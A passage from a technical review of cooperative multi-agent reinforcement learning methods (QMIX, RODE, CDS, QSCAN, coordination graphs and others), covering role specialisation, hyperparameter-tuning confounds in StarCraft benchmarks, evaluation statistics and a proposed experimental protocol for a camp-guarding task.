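$$\text{minimise }\|D\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(\rho_i;\tau_j\mid o_j)+d(\tau_i,\tau_j)>U\quad\text{for all } i\ne j$$

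Here $I$ measures how much agent $j$'s behaviour reveals about agent $i$'s role, $d$ is a learned measure of how different the two agents' histories are, $D$ is the table of all these differences, and $U$ is a threshold. Keeping $D$ small prevents $d$ from being large for every pair.

ROMA did better than QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN and two other methods on StarCraft maps with identical units and on maps with mixed armies, across five runs per map. Without its loss terms, the same network did worse than QMIX on two of three maps and never won a battle on MMM2.

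The roles on MMM2 took a long time to form. The Medivac, a unit that heals others, had its own role after 6 million steps, and the two kinds of fighting unit took on separate roles between 6 and 10 million steps. This may explain why ROMA had not learned to win on this map within 2 million steps in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. MMM2 is also an easy case for roles because its units differ from the start. A battle of ten identical marines against eleven is closer to a guarding task. In that battle, the roles first followed the marines' positions and later their health, and the healthiest marines moved forward to protect the others.

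### Roles as sets of actions

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, defined a role as a subset of the available actions. Their method works in three steps:

1. For the first 50,000 time steps, a network learns a vector for each action. From this vector, the agent's observation and the teammates' actions, it has to predict the agent's next observation and the team's reward.
2. A clustering algorithm puts actions with similar vectors together. Each cluster becomes the action set of one role and stays fixed for the rest of training.
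3. Every few steps, usually five, a selector network picks a role for each agent from that agent's own history. Until the next choice, the agent can only use that role's actions.

RODE has two QMIX mixers, both monotonic. One combines the agents' values for roles and learns from the reward over a whole interval, and the other combines their values for single actions.

The comparison covered all 14 maps of the StarCraft benchmark, with eight runs per map. After 2 million steps, RODE had the highest median win rate, by at least 1/32, on 10 maps, including all nine hard and very hard ones. The methods it beat included ROMA, QMIX and QPLEX. On the five easy maps, RODE usually needed more samples than the other methods.

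Most of RODE's improvement over QMIX came from limiting which actions each role could use. When every role could use every action and the networks didn't use the action vectors, RODE did about as well as QMIX. Random action sets didn't beat QMIX, so the sets have to reflect what the actions do.

On the corridor map, six Zealots face 24 weaker enemies. Earlier methods learned to attack at once, which earns some reward but loses the battle. RODE found separate roles for moving towards the enemy, attacking and moving away. All six agents first moved to the edge. One then drew most of the enemies away and died, and its teammates fought a smaller group. The team does split up, but the roles are types of movement, and an agent has to switch between them to do a job such as decoy.

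The hunting game would probably produce similar clusters, such as moving and killing. A guard would use the moving role to reach the camp and then need a role that lets it stay. If that role doesn't include Catch, the guard can't leave the map for a quick kill.

### Individual parts and a reward for being different

CDS, which Fu and colleagues used as a baseline in football, starts from agents that share one network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a small individual part for each agent:

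$$Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)=Q^S(\tau_i,u_i)+Q^I_i(\tau_i,u_i)$$

A penalty on the size of $Q^I_i$ keeps the individual parts close to zero unless they raise the reward. The team also earns a bonus for behaviour that reveals which agent is acting:

$$r^I=\mathbb E_{id}\Big[\beta_2 D_{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(\beta_1Q(\cdot\mid\tau,id))\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tau)\big)+\beta_1\log q(o'\mid\tau,u,id)-\log p(o'\mid\tau,u)\Big]$$

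The first term is large when an agent's preferences differ from the team's average preferences for the same history. The other two terms are large when knowing the agent's identity makes its next observation $o'$ easier to predict. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the balance between the terms. The published version uses the QPLEX mixer, so its team value satisfies IGM but need not be monotonic.

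Li and colleagues built a grid task, Pac-Men, in which the team has to split up. Four agents start in a central room, and each of the four outer rooms contains three dots. The paths to the rooms have lengths 4, 8, 8 and 12, and only the entrance to the nearest room is within the agents' view. New dots appear only when no room has any dots left. Agents that enter the same room compete for the same dots, and the team loses 0.1 on every step in which it eats no dots.

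The CDS agents went to different rooms and learned a good strategy faster than MAVEN and another method that rewards individuality. QMIX and QPLEX also did worse. The agents' individual parts influenced their choices more in the central room and on the paths, while the shared part had more influence inside the outer rooms. The agents had learned to pick different rooms but collect dots in the same way, which is roughly what a team of guards and hunters needs.

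CDS also did better than QMIX and QPLEX on three football scenarios and four very hard StarCraft maps, and about equally well on two hard maps, with five runs each. In the football test, the team did worse than plain QPLEX without the individual parts, even though its agents had identity numbers. Without the penalty on those parts, its advantage over MAVEN disappeared.

Li and colleagues report these results as learning curves and don't give final rewards in the text. They also tuned the bonus weight for each StarCraft map, between 0.01 and 0.1, so a new task will need its own tuning.

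CDS no longer looks like the best choice. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, policy-gradient teams beat it in five of six football scenarios. In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) also found that their newer mixer learned faster than CDS and had better final results on foraging tasks and StarCraft maps.

### Groups inside the mixer

VAST (Phan et al., 2021) assigns every agent to exactly one group at each time step. It sums the values within each group and passes the sums to a mixer. According to *Multiagent Q-learning with Sub-Team Coordination* (2022), the result at any single step is a special case of QMIX's monotonic function, because VAST uses the mixer from QMIX or QTRAN. The groups help assign credit but don't let VAST represent any payoff that QMIX can't. Someone must also choose the number of groups before training.

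GoMARL finds the groups automatically, by what *HARP* (2024) describes as a "select and kick-out" strategy that needs no knowledge of the task.

*Multiagent Q-learning with Sub-Team Coordination* proposes QSCAN, which uses sub-teams to make the mixer more flexible. Its team value is

$$Q_{tot}=\sum_i V_i+f(\lambda_1A_1,\dots,\lambda_nA_n)$$

where $V_i$ and $A_i$ have the same meaning as in QPLEX and $f$ never falls when one of its inputs rises. The positive weight $\lambda_i$ may depend on the actions of sub-teams of up to $k$ agents. If $k$ is 0, the weights ignore the actions and QSCAN can represent the same team values as QMIX. If $k$ is the size of the team, it covers the full IGM class, like QPLEX. If all agents see the full state, $k=1$ adds nothing to what QMIX can represent. In the two-agent camp game, QSCAN therefore needs $k=2$ to go beyond a monotonic mixer.

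In a hunting task with a penalty of 0.5 for trying to catch prey alone, the intermediate sizes did much better than the full range. QPAIR is a variant that considers only pairs.

| Method | Score, 8 predators | Score, 10 predators | Parameters, 8 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSCAN | 37.86 | 48.32 | 417,745 |
| QPAIR | 6.50 | 24.16 | 51,720 |
| QPLEX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 61,572 |
| Larger QPLEX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 784,058 |

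QPLEX can represent everything that QSCAN can, so it failed for some other reason, perhaps because it had to learn about too many joint actions. QMIX did better than QPAIR in both tasks. When there are more predators, two of them try to catch the same prey by chance more often, which makes the task easier for QMIX. But with ten predators, QMIX's score dropped again late in training. The task doesn't need a lasting split, so the scores are better evidence about the mixer than about dividing jobs.

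### Groups that share what they see

*HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) groups agents whose recent histories are similar. A clustering algorithm connects each agent to the agents with the closest histories, then splits this network into groups by cutting the weakest connections. It picks the number of groups that gives the best separation. The team regroups only if more than a set fraction of agents would change groups.

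Agents in the same group exchange their observations, and an attention network turns these into an extra input for each agent's values. Unlike QMIX agents, group members therefore have to communicate when they act. The mixer is the same monotonic one as in a tuned version of QMIX.

On three StarCraft maps, HYGMA learned faster or reached a higher win rate than the tuned QMIX, QPLEX, VAST and GoMARL, though GoMARL caught up on the map with three Stalkers against five Zealots. HYGMA's training runs took about 36% longer than the baselines'. In an ablation, a team with all its agents in one group learned less well, so the advantage doesn't come only from sharing more information. Neither this comparison nor the one by Ge and colleagues includes ROMA or RODE, so it's unclear how those two methods compare with methods from 2025.

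The groups describe what agents already do, so if all eight agents hunt, the clustering will divide the hunters into groups without making any of them guards. The method might also keep agents from getting information they need. A hunter has to know that a camp is already occupied, but the guard in that camp will probably have a different history and belong to another group.

### Pairs that choose together

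Coordination graphs take a different approach. They drop the requirement that each agent can find its best action alone. The graph connects agents that need to coordinate, and each connected pair shares a value that depends on both actions:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf u)=\sum_i f_i(u_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}f_{ij}(u_i,u_j)$$

With eight agents and seven actions each, a fully connected graph has 28 pairs with 49 values each. That makes 1,372 values, compared with nearly six million joint actions. To choose actions, each agent sends every other agent a message estimating how good each of the receiver's actions would be, given the sender's own best response. The agents repeat this several times per step.

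One pair is enough to reproduce the camp game exactly, and the two agents then choose the split together. Ties between the two splits can disrupt the messages, but learned values are rarely exactly equal.

A larger team is harder to handle. In the earlier three-camp example, eight agents do best with three guards, which earns 10. If the data contain every joint action equally often, the best fit with a fully connected graph favours five guards, which earns 8, while VDN would have all eight guard, which earns 5. A fit with larger sub-teams would be better, but if any three agents can guard, an exact sum needs terms that depend on all eight agents at once.

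Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson combined these graphs with deep learning in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019). Their method learned tasks where relative overgeneralisation made every baseline with independently acting agents fail. Fully connected graphs did best in all experiments, and a version with access to the global state was competitive with QMIX in StarCraft. The main practical problem is communication. *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks* (2024) also points out that the designer has to fix the graph in advance. Later methods learn the graph instead, and *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) lists several, including some that remove unnecessary connections and one that groups the agents.

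### Sub-tasks that a planner assigns

A designer who already knows which jobs the task needs can specify them directly. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), the designer describes the task as a diagram of events, such as "someone presses the blue plate", and their required order. The algorithm, IHA-MARL, turns each event into a contract with a time limit and a required success rate. If the same plate must be pressed twice, each press has its own contract, and different agents can take them.

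The algorithm then repeats three steps. An optimiser assigns agents to events, the assigned agents train, and an evaluation estimates how often each agent succeeds. The optimiser minimises the improvement that the team still needs:

$$\min\;\sum_x\Big(p_x-\sum_i\sigma_{i,x}z_{i,x}\Big)$$

where $p_x$ is the success rate required for event $x$, $\sigma_{i,x}$ is agent $i$'s current rate, and $z_{i,x}$ is 1 if agent $i$ has the assignment and 0 otherwise. The chosen success rates must also give the whole team a high enough chance of success. For five events in a row and a target of 95%, each event has to succeed about 99% of the time. The method needs neither a team value nor a mixer.

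In a chess-themed maze, a king, a knight and a rook must hold down plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After 0.94 million steps, the king succeeded at one of its events only 1% of the time, so the optimiser switched to another route. The optimiser later moved several jobs to different pieces, and by 2.75 million steps every assigned agent succeeded at least 98% of the time.

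On three other gridworlds with buttons and shared work, all five training runs reached 100% success. The three baselines, which did not include QMIX, were less reliable on some of the tasks and took about 7 to 11 times as long to train in a small timing test. Some episodes took slightly longer than with the baselines because the team carries out only one event at a time.

This last restriction matters for guarding. An agent that has finished its event stays where it is, so it can hold a plate or stand in a camp while others work. But guards that have to set off one after another may be too late for prey that arrives after three steps. Klukas and Neary leave simultaneous events to future work and assume that a waiting agent never interferes with the others.

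Giving agents only a role label helps less. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, trained StarCraft units with MAPPO and gave each a label for its type. With an ordinary network, the labels made almost no difference in three-against-three battles, where the win rate was 48.0% with them and 46.4% without. Each unit type had its own policy in both cases, so an agent hardly needed its own label.

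A network that uses attention to decide which teammates to focus on won 79.4% of battles with labels and 65.4% without, but the version without labels also used one shared policy instead of separate ones. With nine units per side, the attention network won 11% and the ordinary network 6%, a gap within the variation between runs. The roles in these battles came from the unit types, so the study doesn't test whether identical agents can divide a job.

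### Which obstacle each design removes

The table's judgements on the three obstacles to a split are based on how the designs work, not on experiments with camps.

| Design | Lets agents differ | Fits the two-agent camp game | Helps exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMA | If their observations differ | No | Hardly |
| RODE | If their histories differ | No | Yes, roles last several steps |
| CDS with QPLEX | Yes | Almost exactly | Yes, through the bonus |
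| VAST | No change | No | No |
| QSCAN | No change | Almost exactly, with $k=2$ | No |
| HYGMA | More easily, through shared observations | No | No |
| Coordination graph | Yes, connected agents choose together | Exactly | No |
| IHA-MARL | Yes, each has its own policy | Doesn't need to | Yes, the plan is given |

ROMA doesn't fully solve the problem of identical agents. Two agents that see the same thing get the same distribution over roles. Their random draws may differ, but it could still happen that both draw a guard's role or that neither does.

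RODE still has the conflict that a monotonic mixer can't represent, but in the choice of roles. Wang, Gupta and colleagues noticed that agents who pick roles at the same time may all pick the same one, so they added the QMIX mixer to coordinate them. But if the roles are "guard" and "explore", the mixer must represent the same camp table as before, and the closest monotonic table still has both agents guarding.

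RODE's advantage is better exploration. In the three-camp example, agents moving independently at random almost never leave the same three on guard for two steps in a row. If guarding were a role that lasted five steps, and each agent picked it 5% of the time, exactly three agents would guard throughout 0.54% of five-step intervals. The mixer would then have far more useful data to learn from.

CDS is the only value-decomposition method in the table that addresses all three obstacles, but it doesn't fully solve them. QPLEX can stay stuck on the wrong joint action, as in the camp game. The bonus also rewards any unusual behaviour, so an agent can earn it as easily by standing in a corner as by guarding a camp. Still, if you have a QMIX or QPLEX codebase and your agents can't communicate, the individual parts and their penalty are a sensible first addition.

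### When the number of roles is wrong or jobs change

RODE's user must choose the number of roles before training. Wang, Gupta and colleagues used three when all enemies were of one type, five for mixed enemies and two for a single enemy, but there is no such rule for a new task. The interval between role choices also had a large effect, though five or seven steps usually worked. In the hunting game, a prey reaches a camp after three steps, so with an interval of five, the first choice of roles decides whether a guard gets there in time.

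The clusters could also be wrong, because they depend on the first 50,000 steps. Agents that move almost at random will seldom hold a defence tool inside a camp during that time, so the network may get no data on what an action does in that situation. Since the action sets stay fixed, later experience can't correct them.

Sub-team size has a similar effect in QSCAN, where sub-teams that are too small can lower the reward and ones that are too large mostly slow training. On a hunting task with six predators, sub-teams of up to four did better than pairs because they could arrange several captures at once. In a task where four agents take turns in a narrow corridor, the larger sub-teams learned more slowly than pairs and ended up about equal.

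Jobs that change during an episode cause a different problem. In CDS, an agent's individual part learns only from that agent's experience. If agent 3 always guards and then dies, the agent that replaces it may not know how to guard unless the shared part has learned that skill. ROMA's roles depend on the current observation, so they can change at any step, but a guard may abandon its role too soon when its view changes. IHA-MARL reassigns jobs only between rounds of training, so no agent takes over another's job during an episode.

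HYGMA can regroup agents as their histories change. Liu and Li state that the groups settle after a finite number of updates, but the threshold for regrouping can't ensure this alone. A team that alternates between two formations would cross the threshold at every switch, which is desirable in a task with changing jobs.

You can test for this weakness by removing one guard at a random moment in each of a few hundred evaluation episodes and recording how long its camp stays empty. For comparison, you can run the same test on the scripted split, with an added rule that sends the nearest hunter to the empty camp. If the trained team leaves the camp empty for much longer, each agent's role is probably fixed instead of changing with the situation.

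## Compare methods on learning speed and final reward

Most of the methods in the last two sections beat QMIX in the experiments that introduced them, but those wins could be due to poor tuning of QMIX. If so, a team that leaves its camps open may need a different training schedule rather than a new architecture.

### What tuning alone can gain

The strongest warning comes from *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Jian Hu, Siyang Jiang and colleagues (not the group that removed the constraint from the QMIX mixer). They read the code of methods that claim to improve on QMIX and found that it also differed in settings unrelated to the mixer. They then varied such settings in plain QMIX on StarCraft maps:

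- Adam instead of RMSProp, two rules for adjusting network weights, raised the win rate on the corridor map by 100 percentage points when eight simulators collected data in parallel.
- Training targets that blend the rewards of several future steps, with a weight λ, sped up learning. A λ of 0.9 was harmful, and 0.6 worked on most maps.
- A buffer of 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than one of 20,000.
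- Widening the networks from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18%.
- The longer exploration schedule that helped on two very hard maps had a limit: 1 million steps made learning collapse.

The table compares their win rates with those in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), for which Yu, Velu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately as a baseline for MAPPO.

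| Map | Default QMIX | Tuned for each map | One tuned setting for all maps | QMIX tuned by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | 90% | 75.8% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% | 39.1% |
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 75% | 82.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 84% | 9.4% |

On 6h_vs_8z, QMIX won 84% of its battles when tuned by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, but 9% when tuned by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues gave QMIX as large a search as MAPPO, covering settings such as the learning rate, target updates and network architecture. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also lengthened the exploration schedule to 500,000 steps on this map, which may explain much of the gap. The scores are not quite comparable, because Hu, Jiang and colleagues report the best median win rate, while Yu and colleagues report the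 median of the last ten evaluations.

Such discrepancies are common. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, collected data from 75 papers and found very different scores for QMIX on the same maps. On MMM2, they still found differences after accounting for the game version, training time and every other detail the papers gave.

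### What remains after equal tuning

Hu, Jiang and colleagues then tuned QMIX and competing methods in the same way on two maps, and tested the tuned versions on nine hard maps and a hunting task. QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. LICA, a policy-based method whose mixer has no monotonic constraint, averaged 29.2%. They conclude that performance falls as the monotonic constraint gets weaker.

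The averages support a weaker conclusion. The first four methods are within 4.4 points of one another, with only five runs each, and VDN did worse than QMIX and QPLEX despite having the tightest constraint. The trend therefore depends heavily on LICA, which differs from QMIX in much more than its constraint.

Their ablation is better evidence. It uses a policy-based method called RIIT, in which each agent has its own policy network and the mixer only evaluates the joint action during training. The agents don't need IGM, so removing the absolute-value step from the mixer changes only the constraint. RIIT learned faster with the constraint in both StarCraft and a hunting task, and so did a second policy-based method in StarCraft. Hu, Jiang and colleagues give a rough argument that the constraint may help because it halves the range of every mixer weight, so training doesn't have to search through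 useless functions.

They limit the claim to "purely cooperative" tasks, in which a higher value for one agent never means a lower value for another. This excludes the version of Son and colleagues' game with the best reward raised to 12, and they suggest that methods with a looser constraint may suit such tasks. The two-agent camp game isn't purely cooperative in this sense either, so a monotonic mixer can speed up learning in StarCraft and still fit the camp reward badly.

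Hu, Jiang and colleagues also reduced the penalty in that game from −12 to −0.5, and QMIX then found the best joint action. Reducing the penalty would help less in the camp task. Even with no penalty for abandoning a camp, the closest monotonic table that picks the split would fit the payoffs only as well as the tables that make both agents guard or both explore. In any case, a comparison should score every method on the original reward.

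### Later results with and without a tuned QMIX

Several later comparisons used the tuned settings. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared the QMIX code of Hu, Jiang and colleagues with MAPPO and QPLEX on 15 new StarCraft maps, for 10 million steps and three runs each. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training ended. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on a number of maps. HYGMA uses the same mixer as QMIX, so the mixer can't explain its lead over a tuned QMIX.

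The football results of Yu and colleagues are much less favourable to QMIX. Over six scenarios with a shared team reward, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of games and QMIX in 3% to 16%, with six runs and the same number of training steps. QMIX may lack something that football requires, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the mixer.

Other recent work still uses baselines with settings close to the defaults. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) trains its StarCraft baselines with RMSProp and an exploration schedule of 50,000 steps, or 100,000 on two very hard maps. Tao and colleagues used 50,000 steps on most tasks, batches of 32 episodes and one-step targets. They had tried blended targets, but these failed badly on 5m_vs_6m, one of the two maps Hu, Jiang and colleagues had used to choose their own blended targets.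 Giving every method the same settings doesn't replace tuning each one, because the shared settings may suit one method better than another.

StarCraft settings don't carry over to other tasks either. *MA-JEPA* takes its QMIX from the tuned code, with Adam, a λ of 0.6 and a 5,000-episode buffer. *MARL Warehouse Robots* raised the buffer size from 5,000 to 200,000 for its delivery task. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark of battles between teams, multiplying the reward by 10 gave QMIX its largest gain. A QMIX baseline for a camp task therefore needs its own hyperparameter search.

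I think most of the early claimed improvements over QMIX on StarCraft came from tuning. None of these comparisons includes a task where the team has to leave guards behind.

### Why StarCraft battles are a weak test

As noted earlier, a monotonic mixer fits StarCraft's damage-based reward well. Tao and colleagues also show why a monotonic mixer copes when the ranking of an agent's actions does depend on its teammate. In their example, two agents choose which of three enemies to attack, and enemy A is already weakened. The numbers are relative values:

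| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Attack B | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attack C | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Don't attack | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An agent should attack B if its teammate does, so the payoff is non-monotonic. But attacking A has the highest average payoff, 0.875 compared with 0.775 for B or C, and the best joint action is for both agents to attack A. In the camp game, guarding has the highest average payoff, but two guards earn nothing.

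The multi-round method gives a rough measure of how often this matters. On the StarCraft maps, its agents took their final action from the second round of fitting about 20% of the time. In the hunting task, the share rose from 30% to nearly 50% as the penalty for lone captures grew.

Many of the maps hardly require agents to observe the battle. Ellis and colleagues trained teams whose agents saw only their own number and the time step, and there were only four maps on which QMIX and MAPPO both failed completely. Where agents don't need to observe the battle, a team could succeed by memorising a division of labour. The same could happen on a camp map where agents start on the same cells every episode.

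SMACv2 removes this shortcut. It randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions every episode and uses the units' true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum for attacks. Teams that saw only the time step and their agent numbers learned no good policy on any of its maps. A harder variant hides an enemy from most of the team after one agent spots it, so agents must share information through their behaviour.

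These changes test whether agents respond to what they see. But SMACv2 keeps the old reward, and its agents still have only one battle to win and no place to hold. Tao and colleagues found only a small gap between QMIX and their multi-round method on SMACv2. The hunting game with camps and the StarCraft maps with buildings are more relevant to tasks that need a split team, especially with random starting positions.

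The choice of maps can also change which method does best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed old results in which QMIX clearly beat VDN on 14 maps. On a subset of six of those maps, the two performed alike and VDN learned faster, so it is best to fix the list of camp maps before running any method on them.

### Measures of speed and final reward

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, with 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps. By default, methods that reuse stored episodes train for 2 million steps, and methods that don't, such as MAPPO, train for 20 million.

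They rescale returns so that the worst method on a task gets 0 and the best gets 1. One very bad method then makes all the others look alike. For a camp task, the two scripts from the earlier check give a more stable scale:

$$z=\frac{G-G_{one}}{G_{split}-G_{one}}$$

Here $G$ is the trained team's average return without exploration, $G_{one}$ is the return of the best script in which everyone does the same job, and $G_{split}$ is the return of the scripted split. A team with $z=0$ only matches the best one-job script, and $z$ exceeds 1 if the team outperforms the scripted split.

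Three numbers then summarise each run:

1. Steps to a threshold: the first evaluation at which $z$ reaches 0.8 and stays there for the next three. Count a run that never gets there as slower than all the others. Averaging only the successful runs would flatter a method that usually fails.
2. Area under the learning curve: the average of $z$ over all evaluations. It mixes speed with final quality. A team that stays at 0.5 throughout has the same area as one that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through.
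3. Final reward: the average of $z$ over the last 20% of evaluations, the period that Cardei and colleagues use to choose settings.

Gorsane and colleagues favour a different final score, computed by playing 320 new episodes with the best joint policy found during training. The new episodes are necessary because a 32-episode evaluation is noisy. If a team truly wins half its games, the best of ten such evaluations will show a win rate of about 64% on average.

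Recording both the best and final scores helps diagnose a failure. If the best policy guards the camps and the final one doesn't, the team learned to split up and later stopped doing so, which makes poor exploration a less likely cause.

To combine runs, Gorsane and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of this mean. It draws as many runs as the original sample contains, with replacement, recomputes the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give the confidence interval. When there are several maps, runs are drawn separately within each map.

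The interquartile mean can mislead on a single camp map, where a run tends to end either with guards or without them. If ten runs each score 0 or 1 and the calculation drops the two lowest and two highest scores, eight successes give a mean of 1 and two successes give a mean of 0. Papers should always report the number of runs that learned to split beside the mean.

### Measures of behaviour

Two teams can earn the same return in different ways, so kills, camp occupancy and visitation maps belong in the comparison too. Recording the number of agents in each camp at each step shows how often the team held all the camps at once and how often two agents guarded a camp that needed only one.

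A single number for how differently the agents behave is also handy. Let $p_i$ be the share of an episode that agent $i$ spends on each job, where holding camp 1, camp 2 or camp 3 and hunting count as four jobs. With $n$ agents and $H$ for entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, define

$$D=H\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)$$

A team of eight agents with five hunters and one permanent guard in each of three camps has $D=1.55$ bits. If all three guards stay in the same camp, $D$ is 0.95 bits. If every agent divides its time among the jobs in the same proportions, $D$ is 0, even if the team's averages match a good split.

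$D$ has to be computed for each episode and then averaged, because pooling the episodes first would make a team of specialists look uniform if its agents swap jobs between episodes. A high $D$ alone is weak evidence of useful specialization, since an agent that sits in a corner also raises $D$ if idling counts as a job.

### A protocol for the camp task

The protocol changes four things, each of which corresponds to a possible cause of the failure.

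| Factor | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer | QMIX mixer with non-negative weights | Same network without the absolute-value step |
| Agent identity | No identity number | Identity number in each agent's input |
| Pre-training | Untrained networks | Agents first imitate recorded episodes of the scripted split |
| Exploration | Each agent makes random moves independently | In some episodes, each agent draws a job and keeps it to the end |

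Everything else stays the same: the reward, the agent networks, the optimiser, the buffer, the number of steps and the evaluation.

The free mixer needs a training target based on the next joint action the team actually took, so both versions of the mixer should use that target. One extra set of runs with ordinary QMIX will show whether the target alone changes the result.

Pre-training should use the full team of eight, because QMIX can't reuse its mixer across team sizes. Every pre-trained team gets the same recorded episodes, and the steps in those episodes count when measuring learning speed. The recordings should stay out of the replay buffer, because otherwise pre-training would also supply the examples that job-based exploration is meant to provide.

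The mixers also need equal tuning. A small search could try three exploration schedules and two values of λ for each mixer, with three runs per setting. *MARL-BattleGrounds* sensibly replaces a setting only if the new one's average margin is more than 2 points better and it wins on at least two of the three seeds. In the second of two tuning rounds, the new setting must also average at least two kills per game against each scripted opponent. For the camps, a minimum for both kills and camp occupancy would reject settings that score well by doing only one job. The final comparison then uses new seeds.

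The protocol compares 11 versions: ordinary QMIX, the starting version, four versions that each add one change to it, a full version with all four changes, and four that each remove one change from the full version. The full version and the four based on it are needed because, if the agents can't tell themselves apart and have also never seen the split, fixing only one of these problems won't help.

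### What the results would point to

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX splits after tuning | The original settings, probably the exploration schedule |
| The free mixer alone produces the split, and the full version loses it when the constraint returns | The monotonic fit |
| The identity number alone produces the split | Agents with the same inputs acted alike |
| Job-based exploration alone produces the split | The team had hardly ever tried it |
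| A pre-trained team keeps its guards without any other change | Finding the split was the obstacle |
| A pre-trained team loses its guards, but keeps them with the free mixer | The monotonic fit |
| No single change works, but the full version does | Several causes, namely those whose change the full version can't do without |
| The full version fails too | The observations, the training settings or the scripted jobs |

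As the previous sections showed, an unconstrained mixer can fit every reward exactly while the agents still rank the wrong actions first. If it fails despite a small training error, it is worth running Weighted QMIX or QPLEX before ruling out the monotonic fit as the cause.

Methods may also rank differently on learning speed and final reward. The monotonicity constraint sped up learning in the ablation by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, so the monotonic team may lead early and the unconstrained team may finish with a higher reward. If any curve is still rising at the end, all versions should train for longer, not only the promising one.

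The starting and full versions should also run on a map without camps as a control. If the full version wins by as much there, it is a better learner in general, and its lead on the camp map is weak evidence about guarding.

### How many runs

Ten runs per method are enough to detect only large differences in how often two methods learn to split the team. The table gives the chance that Fisher's exact test at the 5% level detects a difference with ten runs per method.

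| True success rates | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 90% against 10% | 96% |
| 80% against 20% | 64% |
| 70% against 30% | 24% |

With twenty runs per method, the middle figure rises to about 96%. With five runs per method, a common number in this literature, even four successes against one could easily be chance, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five if the methods were equally good.

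The protocol takes 166 runs, with 110 for the 11 versions, 20 for the control map and 36 for tuning. Hu, Jiang and colleagues collected 10 million StarCraft steps in nine hours on one older graphics card. At that speed, 166 runs of 2 million steps each would take about 12 days, though a grid game may well run faster.

If that is too much, the first 60 runs can cover the starting version, the four single changes and the full version. The four versions that each undo one change matter only if the full version learns to split. It is best to decide in advance which results will lead to another ten runs, and to add them to both sides of a comparison, because adding runs only until the preferred method scores higher would make chance differences look real.
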